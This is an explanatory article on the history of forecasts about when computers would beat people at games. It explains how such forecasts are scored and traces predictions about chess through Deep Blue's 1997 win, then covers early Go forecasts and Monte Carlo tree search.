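# Forecasts of AI in games, from chess to Diplomacy, and what they show about predicting social and strategic skills

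## How a game forecast can be stated and scored

Forecasts of machine play are predictions about when, or whether, a computer program will match or beat people at a game. Researchers, players and bettors have made them since the 1950s, first about chess and Go and later about bridge, poker, the video game StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Most predictions about artificial intelligence are hard to check, but those about games are easier because a game has fixed rules and an undisputed result, which also drew AI researchers to games. In 1965, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, a small, quick subject for experiments whose lessons might apply to intelligence in general.

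Many of these forecasts can now be scored. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which plays Diplomacy and writes its own messages to other players. A forecast's error is the difference between the predicted and actual dates, but whether the forecast was too early or too late can depend on what the forecaster meant by winning.

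### What the games demand

In chess, checkers and Go, both players see the whole position, a property that game theorists call perfect information. Poker, bridge, Stratego and StarCraft are games of hidden information. Poker and bridge players hold cards that the others cannot see. In Stratego, a board game between two armies, each player sees where the enemy's pieces stand but not their ranks. In StarCraft, most of the map is hidden until a player sends a unit to look. Dice alone do not create hidden information, because neither player in a game like backgammon knows the next roll.

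| Game | Players | What a player cannot see | Timing | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, chess, Go | two | nothing | turns | none |
| Stratego | two | ranks of enemy pieces | turns | none |
| Poker | two or more | others' cards | turns | mostly through bets |
| Bridge | four, in two partnerships | others' cards | turns | through bids and cards |
| StarCraft | two or more | most of the map | real time | none needed |
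| Full-press Diplomacy | seven | others' orders and private messages | rounds of simultaneous orders | free private negotiation |

Diplomacy is hard to classify in such tables. *Learning to Play* lists it among simultaneous games, while Robbins, in *The Games AIs Play*, calls it turn-based. Both labels are reasonable, since the game is played in rounds, and in each round all seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Everyone can see the pieces, but players have to guess what the others intend and what they have promised one another in private.

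A game's size is separate from whether it hides information. Neither chess nor Go hides anything, but the textbook's estimates are about 10⁴⁷ positions for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, with about 10¹⁸ for checkers. For no-limit Texas hold'em, a popular form of poker, published estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁶¹.

### Calculating, modelling and persuading

"Reading people", which poker and Diplomacy are often said to test, involves three skills, and a program can have one of them without the others.

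In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each shape at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. This is an equilibrium strategy, which means that if all players use such strategies, none can gain by changing only their own. Equilibrium strategies are often partly random. Those for two-player poker include bluffing at calculated rates, and finding one takes an enormous amount of computation but no knowledge of the opponent.

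Now suppose the opponent always throws rock. The equilibrium player still only breaks even, while a player who uses opponent modelling can notice the habit and win every round by throwing paper. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) describes equilibrium play as pessimistic because it assumes a perfect opponent, and real opponents have weaknesses. But modelling carries a risk, since a player who always throws paper can be beaten by scissors. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measured both the benefit and the risk in a six-card version of poker, comparing a program trained to adapt to its opponent with an equilibrium player on identical deals. Against a "maniac" who raises far too often, the adaptive program won 0.82 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium player (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet, commonly used as the unit of poker winnings). Against a player who calls slightly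 too often, it did 0.17 worse. The paper also points out that the programs that reached superhuman poker through equilibrium play use a fixed strategy and do not adapt to their opponents. A forecast that machines will win at poker is therefore different from a forecast that they will read poker players.

The equilibrium guarantee also requires two players whose gains and losses cancel. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that equilibrium play has no theoretical benefit with three players, because there may be many equilibria and how well a player's equilibrium strategy performs depends on the strategies the others choose.

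Persuasion means changing what another person believes or does by communicating with them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measures it in Diplomacy by comparing the moves a player planned before any talk, the moves another player's messages proposed, and the orders the player finally gave. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany went to Sweden, England counts as having persuaded Germany. The count is roughly a lower bound, because it misses messages that stop a player from changing a plan. In about two dozen games, Cicero beat its human opponents nearly every time but was less persuasive than they were, so a win at Diplomacy does not by itself show that the winner is persuasive.

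### The forms a forecast takes

Different kinds of forecast need different scoring methods. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, lists separate methods for checking yes-or-no, numerical, probabilistic and worded forecasts. Game forecasts come in at least as many forms.

A forecast that names a single date is the easiest to score. "Within ten years" is harder because it may be a deadline or a best guess, and the scorer has to decide which. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) faced this problem in *How We're Predicting AI*, where they reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single year each. Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, or the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one, and made a judgement call on phrases like "within thirty years". Game forecasts are more often scored from the end of the interval, which makes the error smaller for a forecaster who was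 too optimistic.

"Never" contains no year at all, so there is nothing to subtract. Events can refute it and no event can confirm it.

Betting odds of 4 to 1 against a program's victory imply that its chance of winning is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. But if someone bets on the program at those odds, this shows only that the bettor thought the chance was at least 20%, and they may have thought it was 60%. A bookmaker's odds also include a profit margin.

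Surveys can ask for several points on a probability curve, as a 2016 survey did when it asked AI researchers in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The usual summary is the median answer at each point, but the phrasing of the question affects the answers a good deal. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey, gives the example of an AI writing a top-forty song. Respondents gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but a median of 27.5% when asked for the chance within ten years.

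Many forecasts give no probability, so they can only be tallied as right or wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. That is 53%, or 59% with half credit for the partial hits. Whether this is a good record depends on how unlikely the events were and how confident the forecasters were. Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that being right half the time means something very different for someone who claimed 50% confidence than for someone who claimed 90%.

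### Signed error, wait ratio and Brier score

For a forecast that names a year, let M be the year it was made, F the year it named, and A the year the event happened.

signed error = A − F

wait ratio = (A − M) / (F − M)

The signed error is positive when the forecast was too early and negative when it was too late. The wait ratio compares the years that passed with the years the forecaster expected, so a perfect forecast has a ratio of 1.

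In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast in print that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. F is therefore 1968 and A is 1997, so the signed error is +29 years and the wait ratio is 39/10, or 3.9. Muehlhauser (2016) dates Simon's words to a talk in 1957, which makes the ratio 4.0. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that Go might take a hundred years. It took 19, so the signed error is 2016 − 2097, or −81 years, and the wait ratio is 19/100, about 0.2.

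The Go forecast looks nearly three times as bad as the chess forecast when the error is measured in years, but the two are much closer when it is measured as a wait ratio, the actual wait divided by the expected one. Chess took 3.9 times as long as expected, while Go came 5.3 times as fast, a ratio of 0.19. Ratios therefore suit long forecasts better, but they can exaggerate small errors in short ones. A milestone expected next year that arrives in three has a wait ratio of 3 but an error of only two years. The ordinary mean of several ratios can also mislead. For 3.9 and 0.19 it is about 2, as if forecasters had been too optimistic overall by a factor of two. The geometric mean, which treats "four times too slow" and "four times too fast" as equal and opposite, is about 0.86.

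Probabilities call for a different tool. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here each p is a forecast probability, and each o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives four milestones chances of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.125. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. If the 10% milestone had also happened, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average 0.325, so a single surprise can turn a good score into a bad one when there are few questions.

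The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for rain forecasts. He wanted to leave forecasters no reason to hedge or game the system (Brier 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). The score does this because forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly 2025) shows that missing the true probability by 0.1 raises the average score by only 0.01. Brier's original version added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2, so scores in that form must be halved to compare them with modern ones. The modern form is still in common use, for instance in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which ranks AI systems as forecasters.

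Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. Someone who chooses easy questions gets a low score, so *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question. Low scores are also easier to get when events are rare. If a tenth of the milestones are reached, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing between them. Levermore calculated a score of 0.21 for the 2016 survey, in which 10 of 32 milestones had been reached. A forecast of 31% on every question would have scored the same, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

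Scoring survey answers also requires choosing how to estimate the probability for dates between those in the survey. Suppose respondents gave a milestone a 10% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and the forecast is scored at five and a half years. Levermore rounded down to 10%, while a straight line between the two points gives 24%. If the milestone had happened by then, the squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.81 with rounding and about 0.57 with the straight line.

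A forecast of "never" can be scored as a probability of zero, and the Brier score's penalty for it is surprisingly mild. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0% scores 0.10 on average and a forecast of 25% scores about 0.11, so the forecaster who ruled the event out gets the better score. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty if the event then happens.

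### What counts as winning

All these calculations require A, the year a program reached the milestone. That year depends on the resolution criteria, which are the conditions for counting the milestone as reached. Suppose that in 2000 somebody forecast that a program would "beat humans" at some game by 2015. The dates below are invented.

| What "beat humans" means | Year reached | Signed error | Wait ratio |
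|---|---|---|---|
| Winning one exhibition match against a professional | 2010 | −5 | 0.67 |
| Beating the best human in a long match | 2014 | −1 | 0.93 |
| Beating the best human with human limits on speed and vision | 2020 | +5 | 1.33 |
| Solving the game mathematically | not by 2026 | at least +11 | at least 1.73 |

The same forecast was too pessimistic, nearly right, too optimistic or still unfulfilled, depending on what counted as success. Limits on speed and vision matter most in video games, where a program may read the state of the game directly from the computer and give commands faster than any human can. Solving a game mathematically is a far stricter standard than winning, because it requires a proof of how the game ends under perfect play. Checkers, with 10¹⁸ positions, was only just small enough to solve, and perfect play ends in a draw.

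A vaguely worded forecast can be impossible to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that the year 2000 would see "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. Carefully worded forecasts can also be hard to score. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to, but outsiders can see only what laboratories have done and announced. Forecasters can have trouble scoring even their own predictions. In the blog post *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the writer set out to mark one such prediction wrong, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but found the case more ambiguous than it had seemed.

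### Which forecasts survive

Nobody kept a register of game forecasts, so any collection is limited to those that people printed and others repeated, and striking errors get repeated most. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation became a standard example of hype, but Muehlhauser, who traced many such predictions to their sources, reports that Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Most early AI papers made no prediction about the pace of progress. A researcher in 1960 who expected chess to take about forty years would have had little reason to publish that forecast, and journalists would have had little reason to quote it.

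AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share, which favours both very short and very long forecasts. People who collect predictions also introduce bias. One database of AI predictions included Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029, but left out Mitch Kapor, who took the other side of the bet. A collection of quotations is therefore decent evidence of how far apart the extremes were, but it doesn't reliably show what a typical expert thought. By comparing predictions of human-level AI with surveys, AI Impacts estimates that these biases shift the median by less than a decade.

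Leaving out forecasts that are not yet due can make forecasters look either too cautious or too optimistic, depending on the rule used. Counting only milestones that programs have reached excludes overoptimistic forecasts of milestones still unreached, so forecasters as a group look more cautious than they were. Counting only forecasts whose date has passed makes them look more optimistic than they were, because it leaves out long-range forecasts even when events have already proved them too cautious. Under that rule, Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go, already wrong by a wide margin, would not enter the record until 2097. Muehlhauser noted the same problem in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of political experts, since none of its 25-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005.

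The remedy is to keep forecasts whose milestones have not been reached and give their scores lower bounds. If a forecast made in 2016 predicted a milestone for 2021 and no program has reached it by the end of 2026, the signed error is at least +5 years and the wait ratio is at least 2. Both bounds keep rising until a program reaches the milestone.

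## Chess, 1957 to 1997

Chess has the longest run of dated forecasts of any game, and Kasparov's loss in 1997 made it possible to score nearly all of them.

### The ten-year forecasts

In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The world chess federation did not let programs hold its titles, and Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that even Deep Blue's match was not for the official championship. On a strict reading, the proviso voids the forecast. The usual reading counts the defeat of the champion in a match, which makes the forecast wrong by 29 years.

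According to a short encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon forecast only a win against a grandmaster and later said he was off by a factor of four. These two claims don't fit together well, because programs first beat grandmasters in 1988, after about three times as long as he had allowed. A factor of four better matches the champion's defeat, which came 40 years after his 1957 talk.

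John McCarthy, an AI pioneer at Stanford, also made a ten-year forecast. In August 1968, after losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh, he remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, against it. Donald Michie, the host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*.

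Others joined the bet later. Seymour Papert of MIT said that he would have bet on five years. Michie doubled his share and made a side bet that if a program beat Levy, it would be one Michie had helped to develop. By the mid-1970s Levy stood to win or lose £1,250. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled being "utterly confident" throughout.

Levy settled the bet in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. Programs of the time could calculate accurately only a few moves ahead, so Levy checked each position for short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He drew the first game after nearly losing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp, risky opening to see what would happen, and lost badly. He returned to quiet play in the fifth game and won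 it, taking the match 3½ to 1½.

Levy won a second bet, for five more years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In December 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, by 0–4, the exact score he had predicted. McCarthy had forecast ten years and it took 21, a signed error of +11 years and a wait ratio of 2.1. Papert had forecast five years and it took 20, counted from 1969. These figures are upper limits, since no strong program challenged Levy between 1984 and 1989 and one might have beaten him sooner.

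### From science fiction to certainty

In 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book", and he doubted that a program would gain the title of International Master before 2000. The first prediction proved wrong in 1997. The second proved right only because programs were not eligible for the title. By 1989 Deep Thought was beating International Masters, including Levy.

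Levy changed his mind quickly. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces a 1979 interview in which he said a computer would certainly become champion and traced his change of mind to a 1974 tournament in Stockholm. While commentating there, he told the audience that he would be very surprised if an American program gave up a piece for a merely positional advantage, and the program then did so.

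Levy argued in 1979 that computers would become a hundred thousand to a million times faster within a decade. Chess machines improved far less than that. According to *a short history of computer chess*, the supercomputers of the period examined about 5,000 positions a second. By 1989 the best machines examined over 700,000, or 140 times as many, and even Deep Blue in 1997 was only 40,000 times as fast. Levy's conclusion still held up because a much smaller increase was enough.

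The best-known pessimist of these years was Ken Thompson, co-inventor of the Unix operating system and co-builder of the chess machine Belle. Around 1980, somebody asked the participants at a world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Thompson recalled in 2012 that he said 2011 and that everyone else was extremely optimistic. His forecast was 14 years too late, with a wait ratio of 0.55. He gave no dates for the others' forecasts, so we can't tell from his account whether they were more accurate.

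### Turning speed into rating points

Forecasts up to this point rested mostly on a feeling for how fast the field was moving. Chess ratings offered something firmer, because they convert results into a scale. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player should on average score this share of the available points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

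Thompson connected this scale to computing power. He had Belle play against itself, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other (a ply is a single move by one side). In his first experiment, the copies played 20 games at each step from three plies to eight, and each extra ply was worth an average of 246 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that a second experiment of 300 games, reaching nine plies, gave an average of 217 points per ply. An extra ply required a machine about five times as fast. Anyone who could guess the speed of future hardware could therefore guess how well a chess program would play on it.

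Belle is a good starting point for such a calculation. In 1983 it had a US rating of 2250, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and it examined about 180,000 positions a second. The target is Kasparov's 1997 international rating of 2820. That is about 2970 on the US scale, which Levy put some 150 points higher. A common rule of thumb was that each extra ply of search added 200 points.

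gap = 2970 − 2250 = 720 points

extra depth = 720 / 200 = 3.6 plies

extra speed = 5^3.6 ≈ 330 times, or about 60 million positions a second

A 330-fold increase in speed takes 8.4 doublings, so the machine would arrive around 1996 if speed doubles every 18 months, or around 2000 if it doubles every two years. These dates also depend on how many rating points each ply is worth. Thompson's figure of 246 points gives 1993 to 1997, and 150 points gives 2000 to 2005. The full range is about a dozen years, at a time when informed guesses ran from "within ten years" to never.

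Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, over three times the calculated figure, and was at best Kasparov's equal, so the rule overestimated the benefit of raw speed by about 150 rating points. One reason is that Thompson's experiments were small. In one of his matches, the five-ply Belle beat the four-ply version by 14½ to 5½, which suggests a lead of about 170 points. But with only 20 games, the true lead could have been anywhere from 20 to about 425 points, according to Heinz's formula for the margin of error. Heinz estimated that a reliable comparison needs at least 1,000 games per match. When he ran 17,150 games with a commercial program, he found that each extra ply helped less as the search got deeper.

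Thompson had suspected as much. His own results suggested that the gains shrank at greater depths. In November, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) cited him for the view that brute force, or searching nearly everything, might have hit "a brick wall". This may be why Thompson chose such a late date even though he had supplied the best argument for an early one.

### Levy's line and the experts of 1989

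For *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), Levy plotted the ratings of programs' best performances against people by year and drew a straight line through them, without considering hardware. Sources disagree about the date the line gave. Levy said in his oral history that it was 1997, "spot on", and he repeated the claim in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. But *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993) gives 1994, citing a book that Levy co-wrote in 1991.

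The 1994 figure is better sourced, since Whitley reported it before anyone knew the outcome, while Levy was recalling, long afterwards, a forecast he was proud of. Both figures may be accurate if the line reached the champion's rating in 1994 and Levy allowed longer for a match victory. Either way the forecast was good, with an error of three years or none.

Three years is a small difference for this method. Chess 4.7's score against Levy in 1978 implies a performance rating of about 2220, and Deep Blue's score against Kasparov in 1997 implies one of about 2880, a gain of 35 points a year. At that rate, an error of 100 points in the champion's rating moves the predicted date by three years, and confusing the US and international rating scales moves it by more than four.

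Levy doesn't seem to have believed his own remark. At the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would beat the human world champion. Levy said 2014. The average was 2005, excluding those who said never, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Unlike the famous quotations, the survey includes forecasts that weren't striking enough to be repeated.

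| Forecast of the champion's defeat | Made | Year named | Signed error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | 1968 | +29 | 3.9 |
| Thompson | about 1980 | 2011 | −14 | 0.55 |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 or 1997 | +3 or 0 | 1.4 or 1.0 |
| Hans Berliner, chess programmer | by 1989 | 1993 | +4 | 2.0 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | +3 | 1.6 |
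| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | about 2000 | −3 | 0.73 |
| Levy's own answer in the survey | 1989 | 2014 | −17 | 0.32 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1990 | 1998 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Tony Marsland, chess programmer | 1991 | 2016 | −19 | 0.24 |
| Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 1993 | 2010–2020 | −18 (midpoint) | 0.18 |

Three entries need caveats. Berliner's forecast comes second-hand from *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989). AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, gives 1998 as Kurzweil's predicted year, though other versions have "by the end of the 1990s", which was also right. Marsland specified a match of 12 games, but the match Kasparov lost had six.

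Forecasts improved after 1980, but mainly when the forecaster extended a measured trend or, like Hsu, was building the machine. Many other experts went from expecting too much to expecting too little. Hyatt had said 2000 in the Edmonton survey, but he made his forecast more than a decade later after years of failing to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn (one with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way) is a strength and when it is a liability. On a 1991 conference panel, Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta expected conventional methods to be inadequate against the champion "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even at a thousand times the speed (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). Both men described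 real weaknesses but wrongly assumed that programmers had to fix them before a program could win.

Chess players' forecasts could be even less accurate. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) report that when a journalist asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way". The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later in 1988.

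In 1985, Steven Edwards, a contributor to Whitley's discussion, bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won about a year early, then bet his winnings that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995. He lost that bet by less than a year and a half.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue chose its moves by a method that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in a 1950 paper. A program using this method considers each of its legal moves, each reply to those moves, each answer to those replies, and so on to a chosen depth. An evaluation function then gives every final position a number, based on features such as material and pawn structure. The program works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, to calculate a value for every move it could make now. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip most of the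 positions. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops examining that move. In the best case, it examines only about the square root of the full number of positions.

IBM's 1997 machine combined a 32-node parallel computer with about 500 purpose-built chess chips. The general-purpose processors searched the first moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips. The machine was twice as fast as the 1996 version, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had spent months working full-time on its chess knowledge (Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). By comparison, Kasparov examined perhaps two positions a second.

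Before Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, Levy was certain that Kasparov could win 6–0. Under the rating formula, even a favourite with a 400-point lead would be expected to score only about 5½ points in six games, so Levy must have thought the gap was enormous. Kasparov lost the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then found the machine's weaknesses, won three games and drew two, and took the match 4–2. Levy afterwards estimated that Deep Blue was 150 to 200 points weaker than Kasparov, which fits the result quite well.

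Most experts expected the rematch to go the same way, with Kasparov scoring at least four points out of six. Lake (1997), at the University of Alberta, predicted 4–2, and Robert Levinson, an AI researcher at UC Santa Cruz, was confident that Kasparov would win. Levy didn't believe IBM could close the gap in fifteen months either. He later explained that he had been "conditioned" by many years of hearing people predict faster progress than actually occurred.

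The computer scientist Alejandro López-Ortiz predicted more cautiously that Kasparov would not lose to a computer that century if he could study the machine's games against other grandmasters. Kasparov had no such games to study, so his 1997 defeat does not strictly refute the forecast. In an earlier article, López-Ortiz had expected Deep Thought to play at the level of the world's top three by 1998, which was nearly right. But he had allowed until 2022 for a computer to beat the champion, 25 years later than it happened.

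Kasparov and Deep Blue played in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he apparently played two opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but instead played a quiet bishop move that gave Kasparov no counterplay. Kasparov saw in this "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that people had intervened. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the program was about to make the queen move when a deeper search lowered that move's value, so it searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three and found the bishop move. Later in the game, it missed a way for Kasparov to force a draw, which lay just beyond the depth it could search. Kasparov resigned because he had missed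 the draw too.

Schaeffer and Plaat did not think Deep Blue was the better player, or at least not yet. In their view, Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. IBM had also bought the right to play him instead of earning it through the qualifying matches, so Deep Blue still had to show that it could beat the other top grandmasters. Levy (1997) took up the same question in "Crystal Balls", his review of two decades of chess predictions, which showed who had been almost right and by what margin. He compared the forecasts with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions examined per second and one from the yearly improvement in playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. He expected another match only if the world title was at stake, but Deep Blue never played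 another.

The scores in the table therefore depend on counting a single match victory. Whitley understood the Edmonton question to mean when a computer would be "demonstrably SUPERIOR" to the champion. Leading grandmasters were still drawing matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003, and the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, did not lose decisively to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer until 2006. If 2006 is the right year, the survey's average of 2005 was one year too early, its median was six years too early, and Thompson's 2011 was five years too late.

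### Chess as a sign of general intelligence

Chess forecasts attracted so much attention because many people expected a champion program to be intelligent in other ways. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important theorem, a computer would write music of aesthetic value, and psychological theories would be written as programs. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, reasoned that because nobody disputes that chess masters are intelligent, a program that outperforms them must be intelligent too.

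Douglas Hofstadter used a similar premise to predict the opposite outcome. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date, but he was wrong about what kind of machine would win, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

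When McCarthy paid Levy in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing the bet, because he had expected an intelligent program to win it for him and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. He later compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

Studies of chess players supported his complaint, finding that they consider very few moves and rely on patterns learned from experience. Levy estimated in 1979 that a master looks at perhaps fifty positions before moving, and a top program at as many as two million. The second game in New York showed that enough search, with a well-tuned evaluation function, could produce moves that the world champion took for human judgement. It had been reasonable to think that a machine would need something like the master's judgement to play at the master's level.

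The other predictions on Simon and Newell's list had to be fulfilled separately. The closest match Sullivan could find in 1997 for the predicted theorem was a proof from the previous year, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. People had posed the problem, and the software was unrelated to chess.

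## Go, 1997 to 2017

After Kasparov's defeat, Go became the standard example of a game that computers could not play well. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. In 1997, a beginner could beat the best programs after a few months of study. Most of the forecasts from the next seventeen years that people still quote put a champion program at least a decade away, and several put it much further off. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

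### Why Go looked so distant

In July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* explained why the computer's method would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn, and a Go player has about 200. After four moves, there are therefore about 1.5 million possible positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each side.

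Even that search would have been nearly useless, because nobody knew how to write the evaluation function. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go, a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, and a single stone elsewhere can decide that. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. His program had about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic rules, such as "attack a weak group", and considered only five or ten moves per turn.

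Piet Hut made his forecast of a hundred years, "maybe even longer", in the same article. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within months. This was a fair description of how weak the programs were, but it included no estimate of how fast they were improving.

Three weeks later, Finney (1997) reported a very different forecast in a mailing-list post, *Re: Computers and games*. Players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. If that 60% is spread evenly over the years, the chance reaches 50% around 2016. The exact match with the actual date is luck, but the bettors were far closer than Hut. Finney took the odds to mean that a computer champion was not likely soon.

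In 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer, relying on his colleague Martin Müller, wrote that a champion-level Go program would take "many decades" of research. In 1998 Müller had given the program The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won, according to computer-go.info, which records matches between people and Go programs. The weaker side places its handicap stones before the other side moves, and each stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank. Müller was an amateur 5-dan, a strong club player but well below the top professionals.

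The Ing Foundation in Taiwan had offered prizes for programs that could beat trainee professionals at progressively smaller handicaps, including over a million US dollars for winning without a handicap. When the offer lapsed in the early 2000s, programs had collected only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

David Levy had predicted correctly that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994. From then on he told people that programs would not reach the world champion's level until about 2035. He explained in HuffPost that strong players often can't say why one move is better than another. They may say that one side's stones have "better shape", which a programmer can't turn into a formula. He reasoned that programs could not improve quickly if experts could not explain what they knew.

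### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without the evaluation function. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, used it in his program Crazy Stone, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related algorithm the same year. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, judges a position by playing random games from it and counting the wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, break it into four steps:

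1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising branches of the search tree to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Note who won, and update the win count of every position along the path.
4. Add a new position to the tree and start again.

If a program wins 73% of random games after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so the program never has to evaluate an unfinished one.

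The first step has to balance two aims: examining good moves more closely, and checking moves that may only have been unlucky. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule gives each move a priority:

priority = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games the program has simulated after that move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of simulated games for all moves, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 65 games of 100 and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, their priorities are about 0.87 and 1.19, so the program simulates the second move next. That move has won less often, but it gets priority because the program has hardly tested it. When time runs out, programs normally play the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 games of 100,000 is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

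Go programs that used random games improved with faster computers, so Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) was "working with the programmers again", according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Older programs had gained little from faster hardware. When Hut, Schaeffer and Müller made their forecasts, they therefore could not extrapolate from computing power to playing strength the way Thompson could in chess.

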